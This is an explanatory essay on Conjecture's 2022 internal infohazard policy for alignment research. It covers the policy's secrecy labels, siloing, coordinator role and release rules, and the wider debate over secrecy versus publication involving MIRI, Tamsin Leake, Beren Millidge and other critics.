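# Conjecture's infohazard policy and the case for secrecy in alignment research

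## Conjecture and the rules of its 2022 policy

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, especially systems more capable than today's. Researchers train such systems, study their inner workings and look for ways to steer them, and they sometimes learn how to make AI stronger or cheaper to build. The field has long argued over whether they should publish what they learn. Publication lets other researchers check a result and build on it, but it also gives the result to companies that are racing to build more powerful AI and may care less about safety. In July 2022 Conjecture, a small alignment startup in London, published its internal rules for handling such findings, which require staff to keep them to themselves until they are cleared through a fairly demanding process.

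Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture. In a retrospective, Conjecture (2022) dates its start to March 2022, with the founders and five early employees, though outside critics have dated it to late 2021. The founders chose to make it a for-profit company that would sell products. When Conjecture introduced itself in April 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, it listed Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried among its venture backers. The founders kept a supermajority of the voting shares, and Leahy held the only board seat. They wrote that they meant to study state-of-the-art models without pushing the frontier of AI capabilities.

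Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an online collective that built language models and released them as open source. The launch post nonetheless promised a publication model of "non-disclosure-by-default", with an internal review of anything the company shared. When a reader asked whether this was a change of mind, Leahy said it partly was. EleutherAI had never released everything, he said, and would not have released a model that beat the state of the art, but it had been hard to contain sensitive findings in such an open community. Conjecture's default was meant to make sharing deliberate, since staff can think about a result and publish it later but cannot recall it once it is out. The default also applied to the company's models. Leahy said the company was writing a proper policy and would ask alignment researchers elsewhere for their view on each piece of work.

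Conjecture published the policy on LessWrong on 29 July. Eight named outside researchers, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had commented on it beforehand, and Conjecture acknowledged that reviewers had disagreed about some of the content. It said it made the policy public partly so that others could hold it accountable ("shame on us if we break this principle"). It also asked for criticism and hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, since two labs can talk more freely when each knows what the other may repeat.

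### What counts as an infohazard

In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when the spread, or possible spread, of true information causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to include both the recipe for a poison and the ending of a novel. Conjecture observed that people in the alignment community had used the shorter word "infohazard" in two ways, for information that hurts whoever hears it and for information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads. The company's policy adopts only a narrow part of the second meaning, defining an infohazard as information that would bring forward AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The policy does not cover embarrassing facts or threats to the company's reputation. Conjecture designed the rules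 to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and largely left defence against spies and other determined intruders to later documents.

Conjecture gave staff five examples of disclosures to presume hazardous. Three are leaks of code that trains networks faster, of a technique for doing so, and of a theory specific enough to lead to such a technique. The other two are letting outsiders learn that Conjecture has used an already published technique for faster training, or even that it is interested in using one.

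The technique is already public, but the worry is that using it would draw attention to it, which Bostrom's typology calls an "attention hazard". Hundreds of papers propose ways to speed up training, and most produce little progress. If a capable team builds on one, competitors learn which paper is worth pursuing.

All five examples are about training speed, and the policy gives little guidance on what else to hide. Roman Leventov, a participant in the forum's discussions of infohazards, complained that Conjecture had written "more of a process document" than a guide to deciding whether a given idea is hazardous and why. Leventov allowed that the real criteria might exist inside the company and be secret themselves. The complaint seems right about the published text. Its one general test is that staff should start any project as secret if it "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress",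 and almost anything one learns about a neural network could conceivably do that. But a worked scenario tells employees they may discuss an idea freely if it is useful for alignment and the chance of a capabilities boost is very small. The project lead and Leahy have to use their judgement in cases that fall between these two standards. Conjecture said it would write better guidelines after some months of trying the policy out.

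### Labels, lists and the coordinator

Every project at Conjecture is secret, private or public. Staff may share secret projects only with specific individuals, private projects only with specific groups, and public projects with anyone. The policy's example of specific groups was "Conjecture and Redwood", the second being Redwood Research, another alignment lab. Conjecture wanted some discretion even with public projects. A post on a research forum is public, but nobody should treat it as a press release.

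Conjecture preferred to label whole projects or code repositories because single ideas are hard to track. It acknowledged that this is crude, since a harmless result inside a secret project becomes secret along with the dangerous one, but it leaves staff with fewer secrets to remember. Under the policy, staff should also use the private level sparingly, because a choice between public and secret is clearer. The groups that share private information are sometimes undefined, and Conjecture did not have the capacity to formally track every exchange of ideas.

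Each secret or private project must have an access document that lists who knows about the project and what information they may share more widely, which Conjecture calls "whitelisted" information. Anything related to a secret project is secret unless the people who know the secret have agreed in writing to whitelist it. Even then, it only becomes private, so they can share it with a named group but cannot publish it. The access document is itself a slight security risk, which Conjecture accepted because it considered the document important for coordination.

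The infohazard coordinator has access to all secret and private projects, helps set standards and resolves doubts about what people may share. Leahy held this role at Conjecture. If Leahy could not serve, the job passed to "Gabe", then "Sid", then "Adam" (evidently Alfour, Black and the researcher Adam Shimi). The coordinator must follow the same whitelisting rules as everyone else in a secret group. When two organisations share a secret project, the coordinators of both have access to it.

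Everyone else works under siloing, which means that people know only about the projects they need to know about. An employee may tell colleagues "I am working on something secret" but nothing more. Ideally, people without a need to know should not learn how many secret projects exist. These rules are strict for a company of this size, and Conjecture based them on a calculation of how quickly secrets leak once enough people know them, even if those people are trustworthy.

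### One finding, from first idea to publication

An invented case shows how the parts of the policy work together. A researcher at Conjecture works on a public project in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. The researcher finds a way to tell, partway through training, which examples are still changing the model's internal workings. This would be useful to alignment researchers because it helps explain how a model develops. But if developers could use it to skip the examples that no longer matter, training might take much less time.

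The researcher does not know whether the shortcut works. According to the scenarios Conjecture wrote for employees, it is safer in that case to assume that it might, and to talk privately with the project lead or the coordinator before telling the rest of the team. They can then split off a small secret project to find out how hazardous the idea is, and keep the parent project public.

To set up a new project, Leahy and the project lead discuss what it covers, in what form the information already exists, who knows about it and who should, and which level to give it. Any employee may ask for a project to start as secret, and because "the default is to accept", asking is enough in practice. To refuse, Leahy must raise an objection showing that the matter is too complicated to accept at once.

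(Hiding the parent project as well would take more. The person who proposes it would have to persuade Leahy and, in most cases, the project lead. Conjecture wanted staff to do this rarely and carefully because of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.)

The researcher now moves any notes into a folder that only people on the access document can open. After that, the team should talk more than it writes. Conjecture warned in particular about Google Docs, whose version history keeps deleted text.

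Soon the researcher needs an engineer to test the shortcut. The researcher raises the engineer's name with the project leader and then tells every current member, any of whom may object. Leahy decides if anyone does. He can also veto the newcomer when nobody objects, but is expected to do so only if he knows something about the person that the team does not.

In a comment under Conjecture's post, a member of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, thought that waiting for the coordinator would slow projects down. In the commenter's experience, someone with great power over a project but no daily contact with it tends to slow it. The commenter suggested that the coordinator promise a same-day answer on whether to share a private project with a particular person, an answer within two days on adding someone to a secret, and a first opinion within five working days on changing a disclosure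 level. Without such deadlines, the commenter predicted, a team would put off asking, bring in useful colleagues late and finish two months behind. Conjecture's policy sets no deadlines for the coordinator, and this is probably the easiest of the objections to meet. The commenter also wanted a second person to know every secret.

While the test is running, the researcher goes to a meetup and hears someone describe an idea close to the secret one. Conjecture advises saying nothing about the project, even though the researcher may never get another chance to talk to this person. Bringing anybody in requires the full procedure, which Conjecture calls "a feature and not a bug". The researcher may still find out how far the other person has got.

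Two pieces of Conjecture's guidance apply when someone asks an employee what the company is working on, and they are hard to reconcile. Under the policy itself, staff should practise "meta-honesty", which means they need not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if asked directly they should say that they are following an infohazard policy, and why. The best-practice notes that Conjecture attached for employees lean towards concealment. In them, Conjecture advises that a flat refusal is sometimes right, but that "most of the time" it is easier and safer to avoid implying that infohazards exist and to talk about other work. An employee can just about follow both by keeping quiet until somebody asks "are you hiding anything?" and then admitting it. But the usual question is "what are you working on?", and an answer that lists only the public projects will leave many listeners with a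 false picture. In a scenario about this question, Conjecture told staff that they may mention the existence of secret projects, but did not tell them that they should. Another commenter proposed preparing approved statements for staff to rehearse, because having nothing to say except "I can't talk about that" can be counterproductive.

Suppose the team finds after some months that the shortcut saves very little, and now wants to publish the interpretability result. Release takes two steps. First, every member and Leahy must agree to move the project from secret to private. Then every member must agree again to move it from private to public, and the team must also consult trusted people outside the company and get "a strong majority of approval". Conjecture named Yudkowsky, Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as possible reviewers, but had not yet confirmed any of them. The rules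 do not specify how many reviewers there should be, what share of them makes a strong majority or how long they may take.

The policy makes it easier to start a project as secret than to publish it. One person's request is normally enough to make a new project secret, while publication requires the agreement of everyone on the project and most of a panel outside the project. If a member objects to a new colleague, the dispute goes to Leahy, who can overrule the objection, but Conjecture provided no such appeal when a member objects to release, so one person can keep a finding secret indefinitely.

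The Lightcone commenter disliked both steps, and argued that an organisation that needs to move fast should not decide by consensus. It would do better to let one person own the decision, or to let some fixed number of people block it. The commenter was also wary of relying on outside reviewers, because Lightcone's working assumption was that all external parties are too slow and that work expected to take days takes months. The commenter would still keep the reviewers, but have them agree in advance to vote within, say, a month of a request.

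A different commenter noticed that, because release requires unanimity, a secret becomes harder to open up to the rest of Conjecture as more people there learn it. If, hypothetically, each member has an independent 90% chance of favouring release, a team of five will agree unanimously 59% of the time and a team of fifteen only 21% of the time. Colleagues talk to one another, so real votes are not independent and the true effect is likely smaller. Conjecture used the same multiplication to show that large groups leak, so as more people learn a secret, accidental leaks become more likely and deliberate release becomes less likely. The commenter called this a minor bug and preferred a scheme in which the number of votes needed grows more slowly than the group.

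Conjecture could reply that the policy is meant to be slow to release information, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken secret, can't be undone. That defence is fair as long as someone later reconsiders the secrecy, but the rules don't require anyone to. At the quarterly review, project leaders check that the lists of people and whitelisted information are up to date, but Conjecture did not ask them to reconsider the secrecy label.

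### Breaches and reviews

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone who intentionally broke it, including senior leaders, would be fired immediately. Leahy had to decide whether a leak was intentional in front of everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide instead, and the company could bring in outside reviewers. Between organisations, little besides reputation enforced the rules, but Conjecture thought reputation was strong enough in such a small field.

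The policy treated mistakes differently, and Conjecture expected many of them. Someone who let something slip in conversation was supposed to tell the project lead and the coordinator before going back to the people who heard it. The company promised to be especially lenient in the first few months, and wanted staff to report errors quickly so that it could tighten the rules.

In its notes for employees, Conjecture openly acknowledged that secrecy puts a strain on people. Most of the staff were young immigrants whose friends were their colleagues, and colleagues talk a lot about work. Conjecture treated the strain partly as a security problem, since a lonely or frightened person is more likely to reveal secrets. It considered not assigning anyone exclusively to secret projects, and adding a trusted friend to a silo who would know the project's outline but none of the technical details, but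 it guaranteed neither. It also advised employees against telling romantic partners, because everyone else on the project would then have to wonder whether that partner could keep the secret.

The whole company was to discuss every quarter how the policy was working. One commenter asked for a public report after six months, but noted the irony that Conjecture might struggle to write one without leaking something.

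Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a later and shorter version on the company's website, still carries the date July 2022. The rules are almost word for word the same. Job titles replace names in the line of succession (chief executive, chief strategy officer, chief technology officer, research leads), but first names remain a few paragraphs later. This version omits the employee notes, including the advice to avoid implying that infohazards exist, leaving only the meta-honesty clause. It also omits the promise of better guidelines for choosing a disclosure level, without supplying any guidelines, and names no candidates for the outside panel. A team that wants to publish must still persuade a strong majority of trusted outsiders, and the section on breaches still refers to a list of "Trusted Sources" above, but the policy no longer includes that list.

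## The case for secrecy by default

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* gives the company's reasons piecemeal, and Leahy supplied others when readers questioned him at the launch. Together they make this argument:

1. Alignment research will turn up ways to make AI more capable.
2. Developers without restraint will use whatever they learn.
3. Nobody can take a finding back after publishing it.
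4. Researchers can rarely tell beforehand which findings will matter.
5. So silence should be the default, and release should be a deliberate act.

Leahy thought the first premise almost certain for anyone doing serious alignment work on systems like today's. He suggested that one of the main limits on the usefulness of current models may be that they don't reliably do what people want, so a partial fix could remove a bottleneck. Conjecture supported the second premise by arguing that AGI was not many years away, that developers were racing to build it and that they hardly listened to organisations worried about alignment. The third premise applies to private conversations as well as papers. Conjecture wanted to keep infohazards even from people who could never use them, because each person who knows something can spread it.

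The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If researchers could recognise dangerous findings in advance, the first three premises would only support hiding those findings and publishing the rest. Conjecture thought that some leaks would do little harm and others a great deal, and that "it is usually not clear ahead of time which is which".

Uncertainty alone does not favour secrecy, though. Researchers who can't tell which findings will speed up AI often can't tell which would help others align it either. Suppose one finding in twenty is harmful and nobody knows which. Publishing all twenty does net damage only if the harmful one does more harm than the other nineteen together do good. Conjecture put no numbers on this, but said that its policy leaned towards caution because a leak could be catastrophic. Secrecy also keeps open the option of publishing later, but this is worth less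 to a company that expects AGI soon.

Conjecture acknowledged in the same document that secrecy has drawbacks. It noted that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot", and that 99% of ideas are "brain food" whose whole value lies in sharing them. It also thought that staff needed information to aim their research at the same goals, notice useless projects and avoid duplicating work.

### How secrets leak inside a company

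A company could try to keep these benefits by sharing everything internally and nothing externally. Conjecture rejected that option because of a simple calculation. If each of 30 people independently has the same probability p of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is p^30. For a team of five, it is p^5.

| Chance that each person keeps all secrets | Chance that all 30 do | Chance that all five do |
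|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% |

Conjecture gave the figures for 30 people and concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak. The rates are only illustrative, because Conjecture offered no evidence about how often its staff would let a secret slip.

Independence is a strong assumption. Colleagues share habits, training and managers, so if one of them is careful, the others probably are too. This correlation raises the chance that nobody leaks. If half of all such companies have staff who each keep secrets with probability 99%, and the other half have staff at 91%, the average is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 people at a randomly chosen company stay quiet rises from 21% to about 40%. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, it is 95%.

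Siloing protects individual secrets but doesn't make leaks any rarer. If the 30 people are divided into six teams of five, each with its own secret, and each person has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, then each secret has a 77% chance of being kept. The chance that all six are kept is still 21%, because that requires all 30 people to keep quiet. Siloing does reduce the expected damage. If anyone who leaks gives away everything they know, the company would lose an average of 4.7 of its six secrets without silos and 1.4 with them.

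Leahy, as coordinator, knows all the secrets. Counting him as a sixth person in each silo lowers the chance of a secret being kept to 74%, and a leak by him would expose everything. Adding the second person the Lightcone commenter wanted would lower the chance to 70%, which seems acceptable if it gives the chief executive someone with whom to discuss the whole plan.

The calculation also leaves out time. Conjecture noted that people can keep a secret for a month more easily than for ten years. If 95% is each person's chance of keeping a secret for a year, a secret known to five people has a 77% chance of lasting one year and a 28% chance of lasting five. Conjecture said that "luckily" this matters less to anyone who expects AGI soon.

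### Why Conjecture published the rules

Conjecture published the rules it used to keep findings secret, hoping for accountability, easier collaboration between organisations and better policies. Publishing the rules provides only limited accountability, because outsiders can't easily check whether the company follows them. People who keep secrets from colleagues usually lose some goodwill, and Conjecture also wanted a written default to prevent that loss entirely.

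Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who later commented on a draft of Conjecture's policy, had asked for something similar in September 2020. Kosoy thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to decide alone which results to publish and what to do with the rest. As far as Kosoy knew, organisations did not share or coordinate any rules they had, and choices that are reasonable for each organisation can leave all of them worse off. Kosoy wanted a public debate to produce a consensus, or at least a range of reasonable policies, and offered considerations without proposing a rule.

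One of these considerations is a reason against Conjecture's default of secrecy. Kosoy argued that as long as no single group is likely to reach safe AGI by itself, safety depends on a broad collective effort, and "we should expect most results to be published". The case for secrecy gets stronger once one group might succeed alone. Kosoy also thought that some results are worth publishing even though they bring AGI closer, because they make a good outcome more likely.

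In the discussion that followed, one participant proposed the kind of test that Conjecture's policy lacks. In this test, alignment and capabilities are racing to reach separate thresholds, and a result that advances both is worth publishing only if it adds more alignment per unit of capability than the rest of the world's research does. Kosoy accepted this for a single result but not for a series. Kosoy argued that a team whose work usually beats the world's ratio by a wide margin should hold back a result that barely beats it, since publishing it would dilute the team's own contribution. The test is clear in principle, but to apply it, researchers must estimate something that, under the fourth premise, they can rarely know.

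Another participant doubted that anyone could write good rules in advance for discoveries that are by nature unexpected, and preferred to consult a few senior colleagues about each result. The participant also pointed to options between secrecy and full publicity, such as publishing a paper without promoting it.

### MIRI's undisclosed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, adopted secrecy by default almost four years before Conjecture published its policy. Nate Soares, its executive director, explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that the institute would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. The news site Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the question of how open researchers should be about potentially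 dangerous work, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, that people could understand and direct from the start. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He used two comparisons to explain why nobody could tell whether such work was safe to share. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, shows how large errors might be but does not make computers faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, the institute should spread them widely. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares thought MIRI's work might resemble either one, and that it could take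 many years to find out which.

This is the fourth premise applied to a different kind of hazard. Conjecture worried about techniques that a competitor could use to speed up training now, while MIRI worried about ideas that might open up new lines of capabilities research later. Soares acknowledged that the second danger shrinks if AGI is near, because new theory would have little time to influence how developers build it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

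MIRI also thought secrecy might make research faster, a reason that does not appear in Conjecture's argument. Soares reported that he and his colleagues flinched from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. Researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the retreat. Soares wrote that researchers should not have "walls within their own heads". They could have the idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. The evidence was the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI reported no comparison of what they produced in open and closed settings.

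Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, and it would lose some collaboration with the few other people working on the same problems. He worried less about depriving the wider field, since machine learning researchers did not use MIRI's published theories. He still predicted "a significant net speed-up".

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory, and he did not list secrecy as a possible cause. But they lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, and the secrecy policy was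 meant to speed it up. This is weak evidence against the policy, because the project might have gone just as slowly in public. Secrecy also makes the policy's effect harder to judge, since outsiders cannot examine the work to see where it went wrong.

At that point MIRI still kept most of its other research undisclosed by default, and it warned readers that its public work was not representative of the whole. By January 2024 it expected to prioritize policy and communications over research, because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. It was also expanding its research team, partly to communicate its results better.

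### Leake's stronger position

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a small alignment organisation, in 2023. In the announcement post, *Orthogonal*, Leake called Conjecture's policy "a sensible precedent" for sharing information internally. In 2024 Leake went much further and argued that almost no ideas or research about AI, including most alignment research, should appear in public, and that researchers should share such work only privately with trusted colleagues.

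Leake argued that alignment researchers need to succeed before capabilities researchers do, so speeding up both sides does not help. Capabilities researchers have an easier task, more people and far more money, so they can make more use of any published insight. Leake added that if alignment researchers tend to reason better, they need other people's ideas less. Conjecture allowed staff to discuss a useful idea if it had a very small chance of boosting capabilities, but Leake thought that even a small push in the wrong direction was wrong. Leake also thought that drawing attention to an idea could do harm even if it was already public.

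Leake replaced Conjecture's fourth premise, that researchers can rarely tell which findings are dangerous, with the stronger claim that nearly all of them are. When questioned, Leake softened this somewhat, explaining that the post was meant to make people weigh whether to publish, which Leake said too many people did not do. Leake also thought it mostly good to publish research on what goal to give an AI, as opposed to how to make the AI pursue it.

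Most replies were critical. One commenter objected that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's best people cannot do their best thinking in "paranoid secrecy". Leo Gao, who had also given feedback on Conjecture's draft, thought Leake underestimated how hard it is to help capabilities by accident. Gao argued that the field has more ideas than anyone can try, and that researchers ignore most of them. In his view, the valuable knowledge is which ideas are correct, and getting it usually takes strong experimental evidence. Gao's argument counts against Leake's position, but it supports Conjecture's rule against revealing which published training techniques the company uses.

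Another commenter made a rough calculation. More than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, so if the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed that work up by less than 10%. If safety researchers stopped publishing and this slowed safety work by 50%, the loss would be far larger than anything their secrecy could have saved. The 50% is an assumption, and comparing headcounts misses the rare finding that matters far more than its author's share of the workforce, which is the case that worried Conjecture. Someone raised reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method from alignment research that helped turn language models into useful products, and the two disagreed about how much it had sped up capabilities work.

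Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, thought the dispute depended on whether existing alignment research achieves anything. If it is nearly worthless for alignment, any help it gives to capabilities makes it harmful, and people should stop doing it. Chan thought it had some value and had produced very few capabilities insights, if any. But Chan agreed that anyone who had found and tested a cheap way to improve training should think again before publishing it.

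Leake admitted that no infrastructure existed for sharing research privately and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. One commenter doubted that such a network could work, since a community large enough to compete with the big developers would also be large enough to attract spies. Even without spies, Conjecture calculated that if 100 trusted researchers each keep a secret with probability 99%, the chance that all of them do is 37%. Chan suggested forming small, high-trust groups, such as research organisations, that would share work internally, consider its side effects and perhaps release it in stages. Chan said many people in alignment organisations already worked this way.

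## The case against strict secrecy and the policy's record at Conjecture

The small, high-trust groups that Chan suggested would still have to find out whether their ideas were good. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had worked at Conjecture, argued in an August 2023 essay that secrecy makes this much harder. Millidge entered the alignment field fairly convinced that researchers should keep dangerous ideas to themselves, but turned against the practice after seeing how it worked. Millidge draws on personal observation but does not mention Conjecture, so the essay is not evidence about what happened there. Most of it assumes that everyone involved means well.

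### Ideas that nobody tests

If a researcher keeps an idea for speeding up training secret, nobody can point out that others have already tried it or that it has an obvious flaw. Even people who hear the idea often can't judge it without an experiment, because many clever ideas in machine learning fail in practice or stop working in larger models, and some of the successful ones sounded stupid at first. Alignment researchers often lack the means or the desire to run these experiments, which are fiddly, and colleagues may look down on anyone who does capabilities work to find out whether an idea is dangerous.

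Millidge also noticed that people with a secret idea rarely check properly whether it is new. This is reasonable from their point of view, because a thorough literature search is tedious and they don't plan to pursue the idea anyway. Many times, someone eventually told Millidge a secret idea that was supposed to advance capabilities substantially, and Millidge recognised it from literature published years earlier. The person had never heard of it because the published results were mixed.

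Gaps in the literature can mislead people too. Negative results are hard to publish, so several doctoral students may have already tried and abandoned a simple idea that seems untested. Millidge compared capabilities research to an efficient market, where so many people are looking for improvements that an easy one is unlikely to remain undiscovered.

These habits lead people to overestimate how often they discover something dangerous. If one idea in twenty works, a researcher who has twenty ideas and tests none may remember twenty dangerous discoveries when the expected number is one. This weakens the first premise of the case for secrecy, that alignment research will turn up ways to make AI more capable. Researchers who believe that premise because of their own secret ideas may never have found out whether those ideas worked.

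Millidge's sample is itself biased, though. People are more likely to reveal a secret once they suspect it is worthless, and those with a good reason for silence may never have told Millidge anything. Millidge also doesn't say how many cases the essay draws on.

Conjecture's rules offer some protection against ideas staying secret and untested, since a team can set up a secret project to find out whether an idea works. The team can also search the literature without revealing anything to outsiders, so secrecy doesn't justify skipping that step. But a team of five is less likely than a whole field to recognise that an idea isn't new.

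### Who will have the ideas

Defenders of secrecy often answer the complaint about feedback by proposing a circle of trusted insiders who can see everything and build on it. Millidge expected such a circle to be overloaded with requests to judge whether ideas were hazardous. The more serious objection was that most of the insights needed for alignment will probably come from people outside the circle.

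Einstein was a patent clerk when he did his early work, and could have contributed little if physicists had shared their theories only with professors at a few elite universities. Millidge made the same point about AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 helped start the current boom in AI. If the experts of 2012 had kept every later advance to themselves, they would have shut out almost everyone who has contributed since.

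Insiders may well be better researchers than outsiders on average, but there are far fewer of them. As an invented example, suppose that 30 insiders are each ten times as likely as any one of 1,000 outsiders to have a particular insight. The insiders would then supply about 23% of such insights. To supply half, each would have to be about 33 times as likely as an outsider. Under secrecy, an insider may eventually have the insight that an outsider would have had, but the delay matters if capabilities researchers keep sharing their work in the meantime.

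When somebody shared the essay on LessWrong, one commenter objected that Millidge had confused coming up with a new theory, which only a few people can do, with working out its consequences, which thousands may be able to do. Another commenter suggested that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs, was a better example of a lone genius than Einstein. The commenter thought nobody else was close to Shannon's main results, whereas the Bell Labs team that invented the transistor constantly worried that a rival would get there first. Others doubted that Shannon had made much practical difference, because engineers would soon have needed error-correcting codes and invented them anyway.

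Shannon is an awkward example for defenders of a closed circle because, by the same commenter's account, his theory came from nowhere and surprised almost everyone. Even if one person solves most of alignment, nobody can be sure of choosing that person in advance. A closed circle makes more sense when the main ideas already exist and a known team only has to develop them.

Millidge added that secrecy slows work inside an organisation. People can't explain a problem to a colleague, which is often how they notice a mistake, and some become reluctant to share even published capabilities papers. Millidge also saw siloing as a sign of distrust, and asked why an alignment organisation would hire someone it didn't trust. This objection is weaker, because Conjecture meant siloing to limit accidental leaks by people it did trust.

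### Status and power

A person who claims to have a dangerous idea seems both clever and responsible. Since nobody else may see the idea, nobody can show that it is worthless, and the person loses nothing by exaggerating. Millidge compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against a stock, so its price stays too high. A less kind comparison was to a party where socialist intellectuals all say they have ideas for billion-dollar companies but are too principled to found them. Some may be right, but the other guests have little reason to believe them.

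Access to other people's secrets also becomes a mark of rank. Senior staff usually know more of them and decide which new ideas count as hazardous. They can defend a decision by citing reasons they aren't allowed to share, which makes the decision hard to challenge. Millidge thought a cynical leader could also use secrecy to keep employees from telling each other about bad behaviour, to demand obedience or to threaten whistleblowers.

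Some of Conjecture's rules make this possible, even if nobody there abused them. An employee who thought a secret project was itself harmful could complain to its other members or to Leahy, but telling anyone else the details would apparently break the policy.

### A stricter test for secrecy

Millidge did not want to abolish secrecy. Someone who has found a completely new technique that speeds up training 100-fold should, in general, not share it. But Millidge would let people call something infohazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence that it meets four conditions:

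1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. The machine learning community does not already more or less know it.
4. It has no implications for safety and is purely about capabilities.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher interested in neuroscience, replied that this might have helped where Millidge worked but would be a poor general rule. Byrnes first objected that the danger depends on who says what to whom. If transformative AI requires a new paradigm, somebody has probably already proposed it and found few listeners. A random person who repeats the proposal does little harm, even if it is correct. A famous researcher who endorsed it in a conference keynote could do more harm, as could somebody who released code that worked immediately and beat the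 state of the art.

Byrnes also rejected the second condition. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, the first rockets would be worse than aeroplanes, and for a long time they wouldn't fly at all because nobody had invented the fuel. Inventing the fuel would still be important progress. Byrnes thought the most hazardous AI work in the world was being done by obscure theoretical neuroscientists, whose models do nothing impressive but may each explain a small part of how the brain works.

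Instead of the fourth condition, Byrnes would ask whether capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish the idea anyway before transformative AI arrives. If so, an alignment researcher can often keep it private, work on something else and use it once it is public. Waiting does little harm if the idea turns out to be wrong, but some harm if it is right and alignment research needs it now. Byrnes accepted that the answer depends on the details.

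Millidge's first condition holds up against these objections, although it sets a low bar because the median conference paper changes little. The third mostly holds up too, since people should check whether an idea is already known, but a respected team can still do harm by drawing attention to a known idea. The second works for techniques meant to improve today's models, but not for the kind of basic theory that worried MIRI.

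The fourth condition seems wrong. Suppose the training shortcut in the earlier hypothetical example had halved the cost of training. It would not be infohazardous under Millidge's test, because it also helps explain how models develop and so has a use in alignment. Taken literally, the test would even exempt a technique that speeds up training 100-fold, as long as it also taught researchers something about safety. A sensible rule has to compare a technique's effect on capabilities with its value for alignment.

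The demand for strong evidence also leaves a gap, because Millidge did not say how people should treat an idea while they gather that evidence. If they discuss it freely, they may not learn that it is dangerous until everybody knows about it. Conjecture's rules keep the idea secret during this period but set no date for ending the secrecy. A deadline would meet much of Millidge's complaint. A small team could search the literature, run a cheap experiment and then release the idea unless the results gave it a specific reason not to.

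### The first months of the policy

Conjecture has said little publicly about how its policy worked. In its November 2022 retrospective, almost four months after publishing the rules, Conjecture reported that many people and organisations had expressed support but that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy. As far as it knew, one had adopted such a policy privately. It also observed that companies kept releasing more capable models "with no signs of slowing down".

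One small company could hardly have slowed the whole industry by keeping quiet, so the continued releases are weak evidence of whether the policy worked. The lack of imitators matters more, because Conjecture had hoped that common rules would let labs exchange sensitive findings, and a private policy at one other organisation does little to make that possible.

Conjecture also judged that most of its own research had made no meaningful progress on alignment and that it had spent too long polishing a few large projects, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. It resolved to publish sooner, even if some of the work was "imperfect, sometimes even stupid", to get as much outside criticism as possible. Its interpretability team had switched to much shorter research cycles, and Conjecture thought the team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. In a comment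 to Conjecture, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda strongly agreed that people should share small, unfinished results, and added that academics hold them back for a different reason, the fear that somebody else will publish first.

Conjecture exempted infohazards from this change and kept them siloed. For everything else, it had accepted much of what Millidge would argue the following year. Conjecture valued outside criticism of its public work, so its secret work presumably suffered from the lack of it, and the company did not say how it would make up for this. It also did not say how many projects it had made secret, how long decisions took or whether anything had leaked, so a reader who had asked in July for a public report on the policy would have learned very little.

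### What outsiders could assess

In June 2023 anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who fund or work on AI safety discuss the field. They considered siloing fairly standard and similar to what hedge funds and classified research projects do. But they thought Conjecture's policy was among the most restrictive at any AI company, and stricter than they would recommend.

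The critics worried most about the concentration of knowledge. As coordinator, Leahy was the only person with access to every project. Other employees might know too little to criticise the company's strategy, or to notice if the company was contributing to the risk it was meant to reduce. The critics weren't sure how serious this was at Conjecture's current level of secrecy, but the concern follows from the published rules and doesn't depend on inside information.

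The critics thought the policy was too strict, but they also doubted that it would last. As they understood it, Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it, and the company might come under commercial pressure to do so. They said that one investor, Nat Friedman, was a strong advocate of open source, which seemed to them at odds with the policy.

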